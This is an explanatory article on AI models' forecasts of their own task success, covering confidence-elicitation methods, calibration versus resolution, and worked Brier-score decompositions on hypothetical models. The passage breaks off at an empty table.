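# Uninformative confidence and confident error in AI models' forecasts of their own success

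## What a self-forecast is and how it can fail

A self-forecast is an AI model's estimate of the probability that it will succeed at a task. People want these forecasts to help them decide which tasks to give AI systems and how closely to check the results. Machine-learning researchers study the subject under the names "confidence estimation" and "uncertainty quantification", and take many of their measures from weather forecasting and the psychology of human confidence.

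*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) opens with a software engineer who wants a coding agent to fix an error in a login service. (A coding agent is a language model that reads files, runs commands and edits code over many steps.) Before work starts, she asks for the chance of success and gets 72%. Partway through, the estimate is 78%. The finished patch fails, although a reviewing agent puts the chance that it works at 92% and another agent, told to look for flaws, still puts it at 85%.

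One failure is little evidence about the quality of the forecasts. If a forecaster's 92% forecasts come true 92 times in a hundred, eight tasks still fail, and this patch could be one of them. A high forecast on a task that the model fails is a confident error, and even a very good forecaster makes some. Two problems can be seen only over many tasks. The forecasts may be higher than the results justify, so that confident errors become common. Or they may be no different on the tasks that fail than on the tasks that succeed, in which case they could not have helped the engineer choose what to delegate.

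### Ways of obtaining a forecast

The simplest way to get a model's confidence is to ask for it. With a typical prompt, *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (2026) shows the model a question and the model's own answer, asks "How confident are you that the proposed answer is correct?", and divides the reply, a number from 0 to 100, by 100. Models can also express confidence in words, which *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) converts into probabilities. Asking works on any model that accepts text, but the answers can be coarse. *Metacognition in LLMs*, a survey by Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026), cites an experiment in which more than 75% of replies on the 0–100 scale fell on three values. A scale from 0 to 20 gave more informative replies.

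Another method takes the forecast from the model's token probabilities instead of its reply. A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and before each one it computes a probability for every possible next token. On a multiple-choice question, the probability of the letter B can serve as the forecast that B is right. Open answers are harder to forecast this way because "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president" are the same answer but split the probability between them. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) avoided this problem by showing the model its own answer, offering the options (A) True and (B) False, and reading the probability of (A), which they called P(True). The method requires access to the token probabilities, which ordinary chat text does not include.

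A user who sees only text can instead ask the same question several times and count how often the answers agree. More refined versions group the answers by meaning first, so that two phrasings of one answer count as agreement. This is slow for agents, since a single coding task in Kaddour and colleagues' experiment could run for about 15 minutes. Disagreement between an agent's attempts is also harder to interpret, because two different patches may both work. Lin, Lan and colleagues make the same point about an agent's choice of actions in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026), where varied choices may only mean that several routes are equally good.

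The last common method is to train a probe, a small classifier that predicts whether the model will succeed from its internal activations, the numbers the network computes on its way to an output. *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* (2026) records a coding agent's final-layer activations at the end of each action, compresses them to 64 dimensions, and fits a logistic regression to the task outcomes. Training a probe requires access to the model's weights and a set of past tasks with known results. Its prediction is a self-forecast only in a loose sense, because it uses information from inside the model but the model never states it. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that activations can carry signals about truth and answerability that the written answer does not express.

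Researchers have not settled which method of measuring a model's confidence works best. Steyvers and Peters (2025), in *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models*, write that token probabilities consistently separate right answers from wrong ones better than stated numbers do. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) lists mixed results, with one comparison that favours stated numbers, one that favours token probabilities for less common questions, and one that favours agreement among answers. It adds that the method that appears best can change with how researchers set up the comparison, even when the answers stay the same. A finding that a model "is overconfident" therefore depends on both the model and the method used to measure its confidence.

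### Before, during and after the attempt

A forecast's timing determines what evidence it can use and what decision it can inform. In Kaddour and colleagues' set-up, the forecasts come from separate agents that share a base model with the agent doing the work. Before the attempt, the forecasting agent gets the task description and may read the code but not run or change it. Its forecast could help decide whether to delegate the task at all. Forecasts during the attempt come at 25%, 50% and 75% of the working agent's steps, when a person could still stop the work or step in. After the attempt, the forecasting agent reads the finished patch, and its forecast could help decide whether to accept the patch or send it to a human reviewer.

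In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) ask the model doing the task to estimate its chance of success after every tool call (each command or file operation) and again after it submits its answer. They also found that a reasoning model, which writes out hidden working before it replies, can solve a short task completely while estimating its chances, so its forecast comes after the work even when the prompt asks for one in advance. For short tasks, they therefore set the reasoning allowance to zero. This keeps the model from solving the task before it gives its forecast, but it tests the model in a weaker mode than most people would use for hard work.

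### From single answers to whole tasks

Researchers had already trained models to put confidence into words when Kadavath and colleagues, at the AI company Anthropic, framed the question in the way that later work on agents adopted. Besides P(True), the probability that an existing answer is correct, they wanted the probability that the model knows the answer before it gives one, which they called P(IK), for "I know". To get it, they drew 30 answers from a model to each of many trivia questions and calculated the share that were correct. They then added an extra output to the network and trained the whole model so that this output would predict the share from the question alone.

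The resulting forecasts were very well calibrated on new trivia questions. They also changed when the model was given relevant information. The largest model gave a P(IK) of 18% when asked which state's rodeo hall of fame dates from 2013, and 78% when a Wikipedia article on the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame came before the question. Kadavath and colleagues had considered having the model state a percentage instead, but dropped the idea when early experiments showed no major gains. Barkan and colleagues and Kaddour and colleagues both rely on stated percentages.

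A model's forecast of its own success could reflect something specific to that model, or only how hard the question is for anyone. Kadavath and colleagues tested this with two models of the same design but different training data. Each model predicted its own successes somewhat better than the other's, so the forecasts did not measure difficulty alone. For someone deciding whether to delegate, though, a good estimate of difficulty would be nearly as useful.

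Kaddour and colleagues extended P(IK) to P(IS), the probability that "I succeed", where success means completing a whole task through a series of edits, commands and tests. Multiplying the forecasts for separate steps does not generally give this probability. Suppose an agent completes each of two steps half the time and forecasts 50% for each, so both forecasts are calibrated. If the steps always succeed or fail together, the agent completes the whole task half the time. If success at the first step makes the second impossible, it never completes the task. The product of the forecasts is 25% in both cases. Lin and colleagues use a counterexample of this kind to show that calibrated step forecasts do not guarantee a calibrated forecast for the task.

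### Calibration and resolution

A model is calibrated when its probabilities match how often it succeeds, so that it completes about 80% of the tasks to which it gives an 80% chance, about 30% of those to which it gives 30%, and so on. Resolution is the ability to tell successes from failures. It is high when tasks with different forecasts have very different success rates, and zero when the success rate is the same whatever the forecast. CAWCR, an Australian weather and climate research centre, points out that a system can have resolution even if its forecasts are wrong, as long as they separate one type of outcome from another.

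A model can have both properties, either one, or neither. The table takes a model that completes half of its tasks.

| | Forecasts separate successes from failures | Forecasts do not separate them |
|---|---|---|
| **Calibrated** | 90% on one half of the tasks, where it completes nine in ten; 10% on the other half, where it completes one in ten | 50% on every task |
| **Not calibrated** | 100% on every task it completes; 99% on every task it fails | 95% on every task |

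The lower-left case comes from Servajean and Servajean (2026), in *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*. Its forecasts look absurd because every failure is a confident error, yet anyone who noticed the pattern could predict each outcome perfectly. *The Murphy Decomposition and the Calibration-Resolution Principle* (2020) describes a similar case, the sign-reversed forecaster, whose forecasts run in the wrong direction but still carry information. A model might, for example, give 10% on every task it completes and 90% on every task it fails. If it completes half, its average forecast is exactly right, so it is not overconfident overall, but it is badly calibrated at both 10% and 90%.

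Kadavath and colleagues' own results contain less extreme examples. They trained a model to predict P(IK) on trivia alone, then tested its forecasts on other kinds of question. In arithmetic, they compared questions the model could usually answer with questions it usually could not. The model gave the answerable question a higher forecast in about 93% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%. On a story-completion test the figure was 61%, and the forecasts were uniformly low. Calibration on the new kinds of question was often poor, usually because the model was underconfident.

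Poor calibration and low resolution often occur together, typically as in the lower-right cell. When nearly all forecasts are close to 100%, they can barely distinguish doubtful tasks from the rest, and failures become confident errors. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) describes this in small models of 3 to 9 billion parameters, which state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time whether they are right or wrong. Larger models do this too. In Kaddour and colleagues' experiment, Gemini 3 Pro's forecasts before starting averaged 99%, but its success rate was 22%. The two problems don't always occur together, though. Barkan and colleagues found that every model they tested was overconfident, but most were still better than chance at telling successes from failures.

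Psychologists drew the same distinction for people long before anyone applied it to language models. They call the two properties metacognitive calibration and metacognitive sensitivity, after metacognition, the monitoring and control of one's own thinking. *How to measure metacognition* (Fleming and Lau, 2014) describes sensitivity as how well a person's confidence distinguishes when they are right from when they are wrong, and bias as their general level of confidence. The paper lists "reliability" as another name for sensitivity, but weather forecasters use the word to mean calibration. It also means calibration in the usual way of splitting the Brier score, a standard measure of forecast error.

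### Rereading the numbers

The two failures have different remedies. According to Servajean and Servajean, poor calibration leads a user to misinterpret the forecast, while zero sensitivity means the forecast has no information to interpret. Someone with a record of past tasks can often fix misleading forecasts by recalibration, which replaces each forecast with the success rate of past tasks that received the same forecast. In the lower-left cell of the table, recalibration replaces 99% with 0%, which makes the forecasts perfect.

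The same procedure turns the flat 95% into a flat 50%. This improvement may be enough to decide whether to use the model at all, but it doesn't help in choosing which half of the work to check. According to the weather-forecast researchers Zhu and Ebert, statistical correction can in principle always repair reliability (their term for calibration) but cannot improve resolution. Better resolution requires new information, such as a test result or a closer look at the task. Sometimes the model already contains the information needed. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* reports that probes separated right answers from wrong ones moderately well on the same questions where small models' stated confidence was close to chance.

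Recalibration has its own weakness because it assumes that future tasks will resemble past ones. Kadavath and colleagues tested P(IK) on school mathematics problems that were not used to train it. The forecasts were mostly too low after training on trivia alone. Adding arithmetic, story completion and code to the training brought them closer to the truth overall but made them too high. A user who had learned to adjust the first set upward would have made the second set less accurate by doing the same.

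## Splitting a forecast score into reliability, resolution and uncertainty

Researchers often grade self-forecasts with a single number, the Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts in 1950. It is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where success counts as 1 and failure as 0. For a forecast of 90%, the squared difference is 0.01 if the model succeeds and 0.81 if it fails. Lower scores are better, and a model that was certain and right every time would score 0. Poor calibration and low resolution both raise the score.

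A user can't tell from a poor Brier score which failure caused it. In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy showed that the score splits exactly into three terms, one for calibration, one for resolution, and one that depends only on how often the event happens. This split explains how a model's forecasts can be informative and still score worse than forecasts with no information.

### Murphy's identity

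Suppose a model uses only a few different forecasts, say 70% and 95%, and we group its tasks by forecast. For group $k$, let $f_k$ be the forecast, $w_k$ the group's share of all tasks, and $s_k$ the group's success rate. The overall success rate is $\bar{s} = \sum_k w_k s_k$.

Within the group, a share $s_k$ of the tasks succeed and contribute $(1-f_k)^2$ each. The rest fail and contribute $f_k^2$ each. The group's average is

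$$s_k(1-f_k)^2 + (1-s_k)f_k^2 \;=\; f_k^2 - 2f_k s_k + s_k \;=\; (f_k - s_k)^2 + s_k(1-s_k),$$

where the last step adds and subtracts $s_k^2$. Only $(f_k - s_k)^2$ depends on the forecast, and it is smallest when the forecast equals the success rate. A forecaster who thinks a task has a 70% chance therefore gets the best expected score by saying 70%. Statisticians call a score with this property strictly proper.

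Averaging over the groups gives

$$\text{Brier} = \sum_k w_k (f_k - s_k)^2 + \sum_k w_k s_k(1-s_k).$$

The first sum is the reliability term. The second is the variance of the outcomes that remains inside the groups. The variance of all the outcomes together is $\bar{s}(1-\bar{s})$, and it equals the variance inside the groups plus the variance between their success rates:

$$\bar{s}(1-\bar{s}) = \sum_k w_k s_k(1-s_k) + \sum_k w_k (s_k - \bar{s})^2.$$

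To check this, expand the last sum to $\sum_k w_k s_k^2 - \bar{s}^2$, and the $s_k^2$ terms cancel. Solving for the variance inside the groups and substituting it into the Brier score gives Murphy's identity:

$$\text{Brier} = \underbrace{\sum_k w_k (f_k - s_k)^2}_{\text{reliability term}} \;-\; \underbrace{\sum_k w_k (s_k - \bar{s})^2}_{\text{resolution}} \;+\; \underbrace{\bar{s}(1-\bar{s})}_{\text{uncertainty term}}.$$

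The reliability term's name is misleading, because a larger value means less reliable forecasts. Resolution is subtracted because higher resolution improves the score. It can't exceed the uncertainty term, and equals it only if every group consists entirely of successes or entirely of failures.

The uncertainty term is largest, at 0.25, when the model completes half its tasks, and it shrinks as success becomes very common or very rare. This makes raw Brier scores hard to compare between models or sets of tasks. A model that almost never completes its tasks can score near 0 by always forecasting failure.

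Murphy's derivation was long, but Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy’s Brier score decomposition*, gets the same terms by comparing the Brier scores of the forecasts as issued, the recalibrated forecasts (each $f_k$ replaced by $s_k$), and a constant forecast of $\bar{s}$. Reliability is how much recalibration improves the score. Resolution is how much better the recalibrated forecasts score than the constant one, and uncertainty is the constant forecast's score.

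Setting $f_k = s_k$ in the identity makes the reliability term zero, so recalibrated forecasts score uncertainty minus resolution. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) adds that resolution is the variance of the recalibrated forecasts. If recalibration gives nearly the same number for every task, the original forecasts had almost no resolution, even if they varied widely.

### The skill score

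To judge whether a Brier score is good, a user needs something to compare it with. The usual reference is the constant forecast of the success rate, which scores $\bar{s}(1-\bar{s})$. The Brier skill score is the proportional improvement over it:

$$\text{skill} = 1 - \frac{\text{Brier}}{\bar{s}(1-\bar{s})} = \frac{\text{resolution} - \text{reliability term}}{\text{uncertainty term}}.$$

A perfect forecaster has a skill of 1 and the constant forecast has a skill of 0. Skill is negative whenever the reliability term is larger than resolution, which can happen even when the forecasts are informative. Suppose a model's forecasts are too high by the same amount $d$ in every group. Its reliability term is then $d^2$, and its skill is negative if $d$ exceeds the square root of its resolution. For a model with two groups of equal size that succeed 60% and 20% of the time, resolution is 0.04, so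 skill is negative if the forecasts are more than 20 percentage points too high. A user would then score better by always forecasting the 40% average than by taking the model's forecasts literally, even though the model can tell the two groups apart.

Jolliffe and Stephenson point out that with this reference every constant forecast has an expected skill of zero or less, and that some forecasts with real skill also get negative values. They mention Mason, who chooses a reference that is easier to beat, so that most unskilful forecasts avoid a negative score.

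Siegert has the opposite concern, that the average rate is often too easy to beat. For forecasts of European summer temperatures, he replaced the long-run record with a reference that used the previous year's temperature. Resolution, measured with a related score for temperatures, fell from 0.079 to 0.043 although the forecasts were the same. Similarly, a user might already know that an AI model completes 80% of small fixes and 20% of redesigns. This user would learn nothing from self-forecasts that only separate fixes from redesigns, but those forecasts would still have positive resolution against the average rate.

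Wheatcroft, in *Interpreting the skill score form of forecast performance metrics*, objects that skill scores for probability forecasts measure progress towards a perfect forecast, which is often unattainable. If a model given the same instructions sometimes solves a task and sometimes fails, no forecast made in advance can reach a skill of 1.

### Four models on the same 100 tasks

Imagine four models that each complete 50 of 100 tasks, so the uncertainty term is 0.25 for all of them.

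- Model A forecasts 0.5 on every task.
- Model B forecasts 0.95 on 50 tasks, of which 40 succeed, and 0.7 on the other 50, of which 10 succeed.
- Model C forecasts 0.9 on every task.
- Model D forecasts 0.8 on 50 tasks, of which 10 succeed, and 0.2 on the other 50, of which 40 succeed.

For model B, the reliability term is $0.5(0.95-0.8)^2 + 0.5(0.7-0.2)^2 = 0.136$ and resolution is $0.5(0.8-0.5)^2 + 0.5(0.2-0.5)^2 = 0.09$. Its Brier score is therefore $0.136 - 0.09 + 0.25 = 0.296$. The table gives the same quantities for all four models, along with the AUROC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen success received a higher forecast than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counted as half.

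| Model | Reliability term | Resolution | Brier score | Skill | AUROC | Brier score after recalibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| B | 0.136 | 0.09 | 0.296 | −0.185 | 0.8 | 0.16 |
| C | 0.16 | 0 | 0.41 | −0.64 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| D | 0.36 | 0.09 | 0.52 | −1.08 | 0.2 | 0.16 |

A has a better raw Brier score than B, but A's forecasts are useless for choosing between tasks, while B's would let a user pick 50 tasks of which 40 succeed. Most of B's reliability term (0.125 of 0.136) comes from the tasks on which it is less confident, where it forecasts 0.7 but succeeds only a fifth of the time.

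Recalibration reverses the order. It replaces B's 0.95 with 0.8 and its 0.7 with 0.2, which removes the reliability term. B's Brier score falls to 0.16 and its skill rises to 0.36. For C, recalibration can only replace 0.9 with 0.5, which makes C's forecasts the same as A's. These figures assume that the user knows the success rates exactly, but in practice the user has to estimate them from past tasks.

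C has a better Brier score than D. After recalibration, however, D is as good as B, while C is no better than A. A user who can recalibrate the forecasts would therefore rank the four models differently from one who can't.

### Real forecasts that resemble B, C and A

*From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (Xi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports the Brier terms for two small open-weight models that answered factual questions and stated their confidence from 1 to 100. One of them, Qwen3-14B, answered 1,000 questions from each of four test sets, ten times per question. On EntityQuestions, where it was right about 27% of the time, its AUROC was 0.81, almost the same as model B's. Its Brier score was 0.455, whereas always forecasting its success rate would have scored 0.207. Its skill was about −1.2 because the reliability term, 0.297, was much larger than the resolution, 0.040.

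On SimpleQA-Verified, a harder set where fewer than 7% of its answers were right, Qwen3-14B looked more like model C, with a reliability term of 0.480 and a resolution of 0.001. Resolution cannot exceed the uncertainty term, which was only 0.067 here, but the model achieved a very small fraction of even that maximum, compared with about a fifth on EntityQuestions.

Xi and colleagues also trained a probe on the model's internal activations. On EntityQuestions, its resolution was 0.098 and its reliability term was close to zero. The probe's Brier score was 0.097, while stated confidence would have scored about 0.17 even after perfect recalibration. The probe did much worse on SimpleQA-Verified, where its skill was about −0.25. Its Brier score there was 0.076, far lower than the 0.532 for stated confidence but higher than the uncertainty term for the answers it scored, which was 0.061.

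Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Confidence*, found a pattern like B's across a wider range of models. They gave 12 models 38 kinds of task and had each rate its own answers from 1 to 10 on confidence and six other qualities, including effort, ability and pleasantness. Averaged over the models, confidence had reasonable resolution but a high reliability term. Effort did best on both measures. Pleasantness had a lower reliability term than confidence, but the researchers found that this was because the ratings stayed close to the mean, which is also how model A gets its perfect reliability term. The comparison needs some caution because the models weren't asked for a probability of effort or pleasantness. The researchers used standardised ratings as stand-ins for probabilities, so the reliability terms partly reflect that conversion.

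### Resolution ignores the labels

B and D have the same resolution although B's forecasts point the right way and D's point the wrong way. To see why, suppose someone replaces every forecast value $f_k$ with a new value $g(f_k)$, and that different values stay different. The tasks that shared a forecast before still share one, and no other tasks join them. The groups are therefore the same, and so are their shares $w_k$ and success rates $s_k$. Resolution is

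$$\sum_k w_k (s_k - \bar{s})^2,$$

and no $f_k$ appears in it, so its value cannot change. The uncertainty term cannot change either. Any effect of the relabelling on the Brier score comes entirely through the reliability term.

Resolution therefore measures what a user could learn from the forecasts, given a record of the outcomes for each forecast value. B's resolution would be the same if its forecasts were labelled "blue" instead of 0.95 and "green" instead of 0.7. D is recalibrated B with the labels 0.8 and 0.2 swapped. A user with a record of outcomes can swap them back, but a user who takes D's forecasts at face value will choose the 50 tasks rated 0.8, of which only 10 succeed, and will do worse than by choosing at random. D is sign-reversed but not overconfident on average. Its AUROC of 0.2 shows the reversal because AUROC depends on the order of the forecasts.

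Effort ratings are a natural example of reversed labels, because a model that reports more effort is usually less likely to have succeeded. Bhattacharyya and colleagues therefore flipped the effort scale before calculating AUROC, though resolution would have been the same without the flip.

Relabelling reduces resolution only if it gives two groups with different success rates the same label. If groups 1 and 2 merge, the new success rate is the weighted average of the old ones, and resolution falls by

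$$\frac{w_1 w_2}{w_1 + w_2}(s_1 - s_2)^2.$$

Suppose a dashboard records B's forecasts only as "above 50%". Both groups get the same label, and the formula gives a resolution loss of $0.25 \times 0.6^2 = 0.09$, which is all the resolution B had. Merging groups can never increase resolution. Bröcker (2008), in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores*, proves more generally that a forecast calculated from another forecast never has more resolution than the original.

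Murphy's three terms add up exactly to the Brier score when all the forecasts in each group have the same value. Researchers often use wider groups, or bins, such as all forecasts between 0.9 and 1. Stephenson, Coelho and Jolliffe show in *Two Extra Components in the Brier Score Decomposition* that the Brier score then equals the sum of Murphy's terms plus the variance of the forecasts within the bins, minus twice the covariance between forecasts and outcomes within the bins.

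The discrepancy is large when all of Model B's forecasts go in one bin. The average forecast is 0.825 and the success rate is 0.5, so the reliability term is $0.325^2 = 0.106$, resolution is 0, and the three terms add up to 0.356 instead of 0.296. Adding the forecasts' variance within the bin (0.016) and subtracting twice the covariance (0.075) restores the true score, up to rounding. In Stephenson and colleagues' example, forecasts of Pacific sea temperatures, the three-term sum was up to 25% too high when they used only a few bins. Xi and colleagues used ten bins of equal width, so their terms also match the Brier scores only approximately.

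### Information that never reaches the forecast

When resolution is zero, the decomposition doesn't show whether better forecasts were possible. The outcomes may be unpredictable, or the model may have had useful information that its forecasts left out. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado (2026), in *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores*, separate the two possibilities by comparing the forecasts with the best prediction that could be made from everything known about the task.

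Let $q$ be the true probability of success given all that information, and let $s$ be the success rate of tasks that received the same forecast. In place of the uncertainty term minus resolution, Charpentier and Fernandes Machado have a sum of two averages:

$$\text{Brier} = \text{reliability term} + \text{average of }(s-q)^2 + \text{average of }q(1-q).$$

The middle part, which they call the grouping term, is the error from giving the same forecast to tasks with different chances of success. The last part is what remains unpredictable even with all the information. In their example, half the cases have a 90% chance and half have a 10% chance, and the forecast is always 50%. The forecast is perfectly calibrated, but the grouping term is 0.16 and the unpredictable part is only 0.09.

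If model A's information can at best sort its tasks into groups with an 80% and a 20% chance of success, as B's forecasts do, then 0.09 of A's Brier score of 0.25 is avoidable and 0.16 is not. If A's information doesn't help tell the tasks apart at all, none of the score is avoidable. A's forecasts and results are the same in both cases, so they can't show which is true. Someone would have to look for information that the forecasts leave out, for example by training a probe.

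According to Charpentier and Fernandes Machado, forecasts must retain more of the information to reduce the grouping term, and only better information about the tasks can reduce the unpredictable part.

### The same split for other scores

The Brier score is one of many strictly proper scores, and Bröcker shows that all of them split in the same way. Let $L(p, q)$ be the expected score of a forecast $p$ when the true probability is $q$. Even a forecaster who knows $q$ has an expected score of $L(q,q)$, which Bröcker calls the entropy, $e(q)$. Forecasting $p$ instead adds a penalty, the divergence:

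$$d(p,q) = L(p,q) - L(q,q).$$

For a strictly proper score, the divergence is zero if $p = q$ and positive otherwise.

By these definitions, the forecast $f_k$ has an average score of $e(s_k) + d(f_k, s_k)$ in group $k$. A constant forecast of $\bar{s}$ would have an average score of $e(s_k) + d(\bar{s}, s_k)$ in the same group, and averaged over all groups this comes to $e(\bar{s})$, because the expected score of a fixed forecast is linear in the success rate. Using the constant forecast's score to eliminate $e(s_k)$ gives

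$$\text{average score} = \underbrace{\sum_k w_k\, d(f_k, s_k)}_{\text{reliability term}} - \underbrace{\sum_k w_k\, d(\bar{s}, s_k)}_{\text{resolution}} + \underbrace{e(\bar{s})}_{\text{uncertainty term}}.$$

When $d(p,q) = (p-q)^2$ and $e(q) = q(1-q)$, this is Murphy's identity. The relabelling proof also applies here, because the resolution term still contains no $f_k$.

The most common alternative is the log score, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. Its entropy is Shannon's entropy from information theory, and its divergence is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

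$$d(p,q) = q\log\frac{q}{p} + (1-q)\log\frac{1-q}{1-p}.$$

*Kullback–Leibler Divergence as a Forecast Skill Score with Classic Reliability–Resolution–Uncertainty Decomposition* develops this version for weather forecasts. Resolution is then the amount of information the forecast provides about the outcome. With base-2 logarithms, the unit is the bit, and the uncertainty term is exactly 1 bit for all four models. B's and D's forecasts each provide 0.28 bits of information, and A's and C's provide none. The log scores are 1.00 for A, 1.21 for B, 1.74 for C and 1.92 for D, the same order as their Brier scores.

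The two scores can rank forecasters differently. The log score penalizes extremely confident errors much more heavily, and a single forecast of 100% on a failed task makes the average infinite. Suppose B forecast 100% and 40% instead of 95% and 70%. Its Brier score would be 0.20, better than A's 0.25, but its log score would be infinite because 10 of the tasks it forecast at 100% fail. Bröcker warns that when forecasts are unreliable, a proper score may not rank the better-informed forecaster first.

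Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2020), in *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers*, propose a version that takes direction into account. Like Siegert, they calculate the terms as differences between scores, but they don't let the recalibrated forecasts go down when the original forecasts go up. Their method sorts the groups by forecast, lowest first, and pools any group that has a lower success rate than the one before it with that earlier group. They call the improvement in score from this restricted recalibration "miscalibration", and the recalibrated forecasts' advantage over the constant forecast "discrimination".

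For models A, B and C, miscalibration and discrimination match Murphy's reliability and resolution terms, because success rates never fall as the forecasts rise. In model D, the group with forecasts of 0.2 succeeds more often than the group with 0.8, so the method pools them into one group with a success rate of 0.5. Discrimination is then 0 and miscalibration is $0.52 - 0.25 = 0.27$. Murphy's resolution for D, 0.09, is the more suitable figure for users prepared to treat a higher forecast as a sign of a lower chance of success, and 0 is more suitable for other users. Dimitriadis and colleagues regard falling success rates as counterintuitive and say that practitioners routinely dismiss them as artefacts, which is plausible for small samples.

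They test their method on 86 daily rain forecasts for Niamey, the capital of Niger, and one result closely resembles the comparison between A and B. The European weather centre's ensemble system, which combines 52 simulations, had better discrimination than a simple forecast from past climate records (0.044 against 0.032). But its miscalibration was also higher (0.066 against 0.022), so its Brier score was worse (0.266 against 0.234). The ensemble's skill was negative because its Brier score exceeded the uncertainty term, 0.244. Statistically correcting the ensemble reduced its miscalibration to 0.018 and its Brier score to 0.232, although its discrimination also fell, to 0.030. With so few forecasts, the smaller differences may be chance.

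### Sharpness is a different property

Forecasters call forecasts sharp when they spread out towards 0 and 1 instead of clustering around the average. Sharpness depends only on the forecasts, so a user can measure it before any task has finished. Resolution depends on the spread of the success rates, so a user can measure it only once the outcomes are known.

A model that assigned 0% or 100% to each task by tossing a coin would be as sharp as possible, with a forecast variance of 0.25, but its expected resolution would be zero. A model that forecast 51% on the 50 tasks of which 40 succeed and 49% on the rest would have almost no spread in its forecasts, but its resolution would be 0.09, the same as B's. The variance of B's own forecasts is only 0.016, well below its resolution.

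When forecasts are calibrated, sharpness (the variance of the forecasts) equals resolution (the variance of the groups' success rates), because each forecast matches the success rate of its group. Sharpness is then a reasonable sign that the forecasts are informative. An overconfident model's self-forecasts are not calibrated, so bold, varied numbers are not evidence that it can tell which tasks it will fail.

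Published definitions of sharpness also differ. Bröcker mentions that some authors call resolution the "sharpness term". *An intuitive rearranging of the Yates covariance decomposition* (2026) uses "sharpness" for the variance of outcomes left inside the groups, which is the uncertainty term minus resolution. By that definition, lower is better, and model A has a sharpness of 0.25, the worst possible value. But the same paper describes sharpness in words as the mean squared difference between the forecasts and the base rate, which is 0 for model A.

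## Measuring the two failures without being misled

The figures for models A to D assume that the success rate at each forecast value is known exactly. A real evaluation has only a sample of tasks, and usually many more than two forecast values, so estimates of the reliability term and resolution are noisy. Several of the errors in these estimates are in a predictable direction.

### Bins and small samples

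If a model gives 40 different forecasts on 100 tasks, most forecast values have too few tasks to give a usable success rate, so researchers group neighbouring forecasts into bins. Murphy's identity then holds only approximately, and wide bins can understate resolution, as the single bin did for model B. Stephenson and colleagues suggest adding the two within-bin terms to resolution to get "generalised resolution". This makes the three-term sum exact again, and in their sea-temperature data generalised resolution changed much less with the number of bins than ordinary resolution did. But for B in one bin, generalised resolution is 0.059, still a third below the true figure, and the reliability term is still too low.

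Narrow bins cause the opposite error: they overstate resolution. Suppose a model completes half its tasks, its forecasts carry no information, and an evaluator sorts 100 tasks by forecast into 10 bins of 10. Every bin has a true success rate of 50%, so true resolution is 0. But by chance, a bin will often contain three or seven successes instead of five, and the formula counts these differences as resolution.

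Their expected size follows from the variance of a proportion. If the true success rate is $s$, the observed rate in a bin of $n$ tasks has variance $s(1-s)/n$, here 0.025. Resolution measures distances from the observed overall rate, which itself varies by $s(1-s)/N$ for $N$ tasks, here 0.0025. With $K$ bins of equal size, the expected resolution is

$$\frac{s(1-s)}{n} - \frac{s(1-s)}{N} = \frac{(K-1)\,s(1-s)}{N} = \frac{9 \times 0.25}{100} = 0.0225.$$

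This apparent resolution is a quarter of model B's, even though the forecasts contain no information. It would exceed 0.042 in about one sample in 20. The bias is small when there are few distinct forecast values, and is only about 0.002 for B's two groups of 50 tasks.

The estimated reliability term is also too high. If all the uninformative forecasts lie within one percentage point of 50%, they are calibrated for practical purposes and the term should be near zero, but its estimate averages 0.025. The estimated uncertainty term is 0.0025 too low. These two errors and the error in the resolution term cancel in the sum, so they don't show up in the Brier score.

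Ferro and Fricker (2012), in *A bias-corrected decomposition of the Brier score*, show that the standard calculation overestimates the reliability term and underestimates the uncertainty term, while the error in resolution can go either way. Their correction subtracts an estimate of the noise from the reliability term:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_k \frac{n_k}{n_k-1}\,s_k(1-s_k),$$

where $n_k$ is the number of tasks in bin $k$ and $s_k$ is now the observed success rate. The same amount comes off resolution, and $\bar{s}(1-\bar{s})/(N-1)$ goes onto both resolution and the uncertainty term. In the ten-bin example, this lowers resolution by 0.0225 on average, as it should. The corrected figure for uninformative forecasts will often be negative, which looks odd but is unavoidable if it is to average zero. Ferro and Fricker prove that no correction can remove the bias completely.

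The same noise makes recalibration look better than it is. If the evaluator replaces each uninformative forecast with the success rate observed in its bin, the Brier score on those 100 tasks will average 0.225, which looks better than the 0.25 of a constant forecast. On new tasks the replacements will average 0.275, because the errors in the bin rates add 0.025. *Estimating reliability and resolution of probability forecasts* (2011) makes the general point that the terms calculated from a sample overstate what recalibration could achieve. Evaluators can avoid this problem by learning the recalibration from one set of tasks and scoring it on another.

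### Comparing a 50% model with a 95% model

Two weather services that forecast rain for the same city face the same outcomes, so they have the same uncertainty term. A model that forecasts its own success is scored on its own outcomes, so a stronger model has a different uncertainty term and therefore a different maximum resolution. The maximum is 0.25 for a model that completes 50% of its tasks and 0.0475 for one that completes 95%. The 95% model cannot reach Model B's resolution of 0.09 even if it predicts every outcome perfectly.

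Suppose a model succeeds on 95 of 100 tasks and gives a lower forecast to 10 of the 100, including all five failures. Its resolution is $0.9(1-0.95)^2 + 0.1(0.5-0.95)^2 = 0.0225$, a quarter of B's, although a user who checked only those 10 tasks would catch every failure. The table adds another model with a 95% success rate, which gives the lower forecast to 23 tasks, including four of the five failures. The last column shows a share of information, which uses the log score instead of the Brier score.

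| Model | Success rate | Resolution | Resolution ÷ uncertainty term | AUROC | Share of information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
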